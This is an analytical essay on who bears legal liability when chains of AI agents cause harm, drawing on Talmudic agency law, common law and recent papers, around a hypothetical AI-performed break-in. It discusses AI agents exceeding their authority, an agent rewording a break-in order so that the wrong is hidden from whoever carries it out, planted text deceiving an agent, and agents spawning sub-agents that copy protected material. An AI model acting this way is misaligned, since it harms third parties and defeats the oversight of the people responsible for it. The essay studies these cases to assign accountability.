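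Under section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only if he has actual or apparent authority to do so. Apparent authority exists when the principal's own conduct leads an outsider to reasonably believe that the agent has permission. The sub-agent is then an agent of both the appointing agent and the principal, and what he does within his authority affects the principal as if the appointing agent had done it.

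In *De Bussche v Alt* (1878), a shipowner asked a firm in China to sell his ship for at least $90,000. With the owner's consent, the firm appointed Alt, a merchant in Japan, to make the sale. Alt bought the ship himself for $90,000 and resold it for $160,000. The English Court of Appeal made him hand over the profit to the owner, even though the firm, rather than the owner, had appointed him.

Someone an agent hires may be a sub-agent or simply another agent of the same principal. A cashier hired by a shop manager is the owner's agent, and the manager does not answer for her mistakes merely because he hired her. An estate agent who sends her own assistant to show a house, however, has appointed a sub-agent. If the assistant lies to a buyer about the roof, the buyer may have a claim against the assistant, the estate agent and the seller.

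A business that hires an independent contractor is usually not vicariously liable for physical accidents or break-ins by the contractor or its workers. If a shop hires a delivery firm, for example, vicarious liability for the drivers normally extends only to the firm. But if a shop's employee, with authority, takes on helpers for the shop, the shop can be liable for their torts as their employer.

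Section 3.15 applies awkwardly to the retailer, because the Institute held that only a person can be an agent. If the retailer's software is an instrumentality, it cannot appoint anyone, and the retailer itself hired the research company through the software. In law there is then a single contract between two companies, with the research company as a contractor, even though engineers would draw the arrangement as a chain of agents.

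The result would be different if the retailer's agent had created a new agent on the retailer's own system to do the research. The retailer would then be the deployer of the agent that broke in, with no contractor in between. Its liability could therefore depend on whether its software hired a contractor or created another agent, a choice the software may make without any human noticing. This is an unattractive result, and it gives businesses a reason to configure their agents to send risky work to contractors.

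### Meat for the guests

*Mishnayos Meilah Perek 6 Mishnah 1* discusses a chain of delegation in which people exceed their instructions. A householder who unknowingly has Temple meat served to his guests is liable, which is an exception to the rule against agency for wrongdoing. *Me'ila 21a-b* (2019) explains that the offering is due only for accidental misuse, so the agent never had to choose between God's command and the householder's.

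If the householder asks for meat and the agent serves liver, the agent is liable and the householder is not, because the agent has abandoned the errand and acted on his own.

In a harder case, the householder offers each guest one piece, the agent offers two and the guests take three, so liability is divided piece by piece. The householder is still liable because an agent who adds to an errand has still performed it, and each guest did receive the piece that the householder offered. In Hadran's translation of the Talmud, Rav Sheshet explains that the Mishnah includes the case to rule out the argument that the householder escapes liability because the agent changed the order, as he did with the liver.

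Obadiah of Bartenura adds that the agent is liable only if he offers the extra piece on his own account. If he offers it in the householder's name, he has only added to the householder's errand and is exempt. The householder remains liable because his words were carried out, but that reason covers only the piece he authorised, so it is unclear who answers for the other one. English judges similarly asked whether the petrol station attendant who beat a customer purported to act for the supermarket. But under their approach, acting in the employer's name extends the employer's liability and does not excuse the employee.

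A common-law court would also define the errand more broadly. A waiter who serves two pieces when his employer said one, or who brings liver, is still serving dinner, so his employer would normally be liable for any tort he committed in doing so. The employer is not liable for what the guests take for themselves, because they are not his employees. Under respondeat superior, the employer and the waiter are both liable for the whole of the waiter's wrong, whereas under the Mishnah each person is liable for the piece he added.

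The Mishnah can divide liability by pieces because each piece is a separate misuse, but the rival suffered one break-in and one loss. If the retailer asked for a forecast from public information and received that plus a stolen file, the Mishnah's reasoning would make the retailer responsible only for the public information, which harmed nobody, and whoever added the file liable for the entire $400,000.

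Splitting a wrong can also leave nobody liable. Misuse requires property worth at least a *peruta*, the smallest coin. In another ruling in Hadran's text, a householder gives his agent one consecrated *peruta* and tells him to spend half on lamps and half on wicks. The agent spends it all on wicks. Only half the coin was spent as the householder wanted, so neither man reaches the minimum and both are exempt. AI agents could similarly divide an intrusion, with one finding a password, another testing it and a third copying the file. A court that judged each step separately might find none serious enough for liability.

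The rabbis disagreed about whether a poor result counts as doing the errand. A householder gives his agent two consecrated coins for a citron, and the agent buys a citron with one and a pomegranate with the other. The majority hold both men liable. Rabbi Judah exempts the householder, who can say that he wanted a large citron worth both coins and got a small, bad one. Rabbi Judah agrees with the majority about beans, which cost the same per measure however many one buys, so a smaller quantity is plainly part of what the householder ordered.

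### A monkey in the middle

Some links in a chain need no legal capacity. A monkey or elephant, for example, can carry the food that extends a person's Sabbath limit (Eruvin 31b). The sender has to watch the animal arrive, but he need not see the person at the other end take the food, because the scholars presumed that a human agent carries out his errand and did not presume the same of an animal.

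A bill of divorce sent by courier works the same way. The husband appoints an agent in his wife's town, who receives the document from the courier and gives it to her.

When the retailer orders the break-in and its agent forwards the order unchanged, that agent does little more than the monkey did. But the precedent also requires a competent person at the receiving end, and this order went to another AI agent. If an employee of the research company had read the order and told that second agent to proceed, the employee could be held liable under the Talmudic rule.

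Middle agents sometimes change a task before passing it on. *Delegated Misalignment* (2026) distinguishes an agent that refuses a task or does it alone, one that passes it on word for word, and one that passes on an altered version. An agent altering the task may split it up, rephrase its purpose or leave out sensitive context. In the study, the receiving agent sees only the instruction, not the original request or the reasoning behind it.

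An altered instruction can therefore hide the wrong from whoever carries it out. Suppose the retailer's agent turns "break into the rival's system" into "log in here with this password and download the price file". Even a conscientious person at the end of the chain might see no reason to refuse. The Tosafists held a thief liable when his messenger did not know that the ox was someone else's. Under their approach, a retailer that ordered the break-in could not defend itself by arguing that the last person in the chain should have refused. If the retailer's order was lawful and its agent invented the login instruction, this reasoning would not make the retailer liable, because no human deceived anybody.

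### Several companies behind one act

A single AI agent involves several companies. In the retailer's case, a developer trained the model, the research company gave it a task and permissions, and another firm may have supplied the browser it used. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) proposes that anything able to make its own decisions should answer for them. A model can decline to respond to a prompt, and the business that builds an agent on the model can decline to act on the response, so under this proposal both would answer for their decisions. The proposal also gives the agent's owner "ultimate responsibility". This resembles di Trani's view that both the sender and the agent can be responsible for a wrong, but only the owner's share of the responsibility is useful to a victim.

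Gabison and Xian examine how liability might work in systems of many agents, where an "orchestrator" typically divides a task and assigns the parts. They argue that if courts held only the parties behind the orchestrator liable, nobody would have a reason to improve the agents below it. They say a court could spread liability more widely by making each defendant pay for its own contribution, or by imposing joint and several liability, which lets the victim collect the full amount from any defendant.

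The difference matters when a defendant cannot pay. Suppose the rival loses $400,000, and a court holds the research company responsible for 50% of the loss, the developer for 30% and the retailer for 20%. The research company has only $40,000. If each company pays only its own share, the rival collects $40,000, $120,000 and $80,000, for a total of $240,000. Under joint and several liability, it can recover the missing $160,000 from the developer or the retailer. Gabison and Xian expect courts to prefer joint and several liability when they cannot disentangle the causes, which will often be true of AI agents. This rule protects the rival, but it can make a company that played a minor part pay most of the damages.

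They also suggest that courts may infer carelessness from the harm itself when a system is too opaque to examine, or treat the use of many agents as a risky activity subject to strict liability. They recommend that companies divide liability among themselves by contract. Such a contract can determine who reimburses whom, but it cannot reduce what the companies owe a rival that never signed it.

One of Gabison and Xian's hypothetical cases resembles the retailer's. Peter hires ABC to send a birthday cake from New York to Salt Lake City. ABC's AI system engages Delivery Express for the flight and Drone Delivery for the last stretch, and a drone drops the cake on Victoria. She sues all four. Gabison and Xian don't decide who is liable, but the rules on contractors resolve much of it. Peter bought a service and had no say in how the drone flew, so he should not pay. Drone Delivery is the obvious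 defendant, along with the drone's maker if the drone was defective. ABC would be liable if its system chose Drone Delivery carelessly. Delivery Express only flew the cake to Utah, and Victoria would need evidence that it did something wrong.

Gabison and Xian's real example is *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which lawyers for Mata, an injured passenger, filed a brief citing court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. They trace the delegation from Mata to his law firm, then to its lawyers, and then to ChatGPT. The judge penalised the lawyers and the firm but not OpenAI, because the lawyers still owed the court accurate information after delegating the research, and they had defended the false citations for weeks.

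*Delegation Rights* (2026) would assign each risk to the party best able to control it. The company that provides an agent would be liable when the agent exceeds its authority, the account holder when he gives it unlawful instructions, and the platform the agent enters when its security is careless. Under this scheme, the retailer would pay if it ordered the break-in, and otherwise the agent's provider would pay, though the rival might bear part of the loss for leaving a password exposed. The rule's main attraction is that it also gives victims a reason to take care, but the paper's economic model does not prove that it is the right rule.

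### A record of who authorised what

Applying any of these rules requires evidence of what each party asked for. *HDP* (2026) notes that an agent far down a chain has no standard way to check whether a human authorised the action it is about to take. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to do this for agents that use websites and other services. A user issues a digital credential that identifies the agent, the user and the actions the user permits. The agent presents it to a website or another agent, which can verify all three before acting.

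The credential can also carry limits from one agent to the next. South and colleagues imagine a project-management agent, Alice, that needs financial data from an accounting agent, Bob. Alice forwards the user's request with a description of what the user allowed. Bob replies with a more precise statement of that permission, such as access to read two columns of one dataset, and Alice or the user approves it. Bob then keeps a receipt of what it opened.

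HDP records the chain of delegation. Each agent adds a signed entry when it passes on the task, and anyone can check the whole sequence with the issuer's public key. The survey of access control describes tokens that let an agent pass on fewer permissions than it holds but never more. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) lists further limits, including a maximum number of handovers and a requirement that several principals approve. Setting the maximum to zero would enforce the old maxim that a delegate may not delegate.

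In the retailer's case, such a record would show whether the retailer ordered a break-in or asked for a forecast from public sources. It might not have prevented the intrusion, because the rival's system accepted a password and would have let the agent in unless it also required a credential. South and colleagues acknowledge that some limits work only if the other party enforces them.

Planted text can change an agent's behaviour after the agent has passed every check. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) therefore proposes two records. For the first, the deployer's own system, which the model does not control, signs a digital fingerprint of everything the agent sends out. The second stores the authorisation for each handover. In the strictest version, both companies must sign a handover, so a thief who steals the research company's key cannot forge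 an order from the retailer. With these records, investigators could establish what the agent sent and who gave it the task, but not why it acted as it did.

South and colleagues argue that verified authority would reduce the need for the doctrine of apparent authority. Verification would help a supplier who is unsure whether an AI agent may place an order, but not the rival, which lost a file without ever relying on anyone's apparent authority.

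Two other proposals attach consequences to each handover. In *RAILS* (2026), the agent that delegates a task and the agent that accepts it both sign a new obligation, and the delegating agent's record reflects which agent it chose and on what terms. Tomašev and colleagues suggest "liability firebreaks", points at which an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal for new authority. Since software has no money, a company would have to accept the liability for it. The firebreak then has much the same effect as section 3.15, which makes an appointing agent responsible to the principal for a sub-agent. A promise to the retailer would protect the retailer, but it would help the rival only if it also covered outsiders.

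### The Operational Agency Graph

*Operational Agency* proposes that courts organise this evidence in an Operational Agency Graph. People, companies and AI agents appear as points, and arrows between them represent designs, commands and handovers. The court labels each arrow heavy, moderate or light according to how much that design, command or handover contributed to the harm. It considers what goal the AI agent was given, whether anyone could foresee the harm, and whether the safeguards were adequate. AI agents cannot be liable, so the court follows the arrows back from them to people and companies.

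In the worked example, a user asks an AI agent for a report on market trends, and the agent creates other agents that copy protected material on a large scale. The developer had rewarded the agent for gathering data quickly, the agent's logs contained warnings of probable infringement, and its only safeguard was a list of known pirate sites. The developer therefore bears heavy responsibility, while the user bears little because his request was innocent and the system gave him no notice of the other agents. If he had told the agent to bypass a competitor's access restrictions, he would bear heavy responsibility too.

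The retailer's case fits this scheme well. The retailer's arrow is heavy if it ordered the break-in and light if it asked for a lawful forecast. The worked example has no separate deployer, so this case needs an additional arrow for the research company. That arrow would be heavy if the company ignored a log entry indicating that the password probably belonged to someone else. In the deceived variant, the heaviest arrow comes from the person who planted the text.

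The graph is a good way to organize a complicated trial, but its labels do not show how much each party owes. Two heavy arrows might mean that both companies owe equal shares or that each is liable for the full amount. According to the paper, a malicious user's prompt can displace the developer's negligence as the legal cause, yet the developer may still be liable. A court would have to settle the developer's liability under ordinary law before it could use the graph to decide who pays.

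### Who pays the $400,000

If human investigators had done the work, the retailer's case would be fairly clear under both traditions. Passing the order through several people would not change the Talmudic result, because each person who passed it on would be only a sender to the next.

In Jewish law, who is liable for an AI agent's wrong depends on what the agent is compared to. If it is like a yard, Ravina's test favours holding a retailer that ordered the break-in liable, but the yard in the Talmud belongs to the thief, while this agent belongs to another company. The yard comparison also gives no answer when nobody intended a wrong. Maimonides' ruling on a child with a flame would make the research company liable if web access and passwords make an AI agent dangerous enough to count as such a child.

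In the law of animals, Maimonides rules that someone who sets another man's dog on a person owes no damages, though he is liable by the laws of Heaven. The dog's owner pays half the damage because he should have known that the dog would respond. Applied to AI, this rule would make the research company pay up to $200,000 whether the retailer ordered the break-in or a stranger planted the text. Neither the retailer nor the stranger would have to pay, so the rule would do little to deter people from planting such texts.

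In the table, "careless" means the rival has to prove carelessness and, in many American courts, would also have to overcome the limits on claims for purely financial loss.

| Rule | The retailer ordered the break-in | The order was lawful | A planted text deceived the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talmudic rule, human investigator | The investigator | The investigator | Tosafists: perhaps whoever planted the text. HaKohen: no clear answer |
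| AI agent as a yard | Probably the retailer | No answer | No clear answer, since whoever planted the text does not own the agent |
| AI agent as a child with a coal | Tosafists: nobody in court. Ritva: the retailer | Nobody in court | Tosafists: nobody in court. Ritva: perhaps whoever planted the text |
| AI agent as a child with a flame (Maimonides) | The research company | The research company | The research company |
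| AI agent as an animal | The research company, up to half | The research company, up to half, or in full after three incidents | The research company, up to half |
| Common law, human investigator | The investigator, the research company and the retailer | The investigator and the research company | Whoever planted the text; the research company if its investigator was careless |
| AI agent as an instrumentality | The retailer; the research company if careless | The research company if careless; otherwise perhaps nobody | Whoever planted the text; the research company if careless |
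| AI agent as a servant (Lior) | The retailer for its order; the research company, perhaps with the developer | The research company, perhaps with the developer | Whoever planted the text, or the developer if nobody can find that person |
| Strict liability for businesses that deploy AI agents | The retailer for its order, and the research company | The research company | The research company, which can then sue whoever planted the text |
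| *Operational Agency* | Heavy arrow from the retailer; no sum | Depends on the companies' safeguards and logs; no sum | Heavy arrow from whoever planted the text; no sum |

If the retailer asked for a lawful forecast but later learned that the figures came from a stolen file and used them anyway, an American court could hold it liable for misusing a trade secret. The rival would not have to prove that any AI agent had acted on the retailer's behalf.
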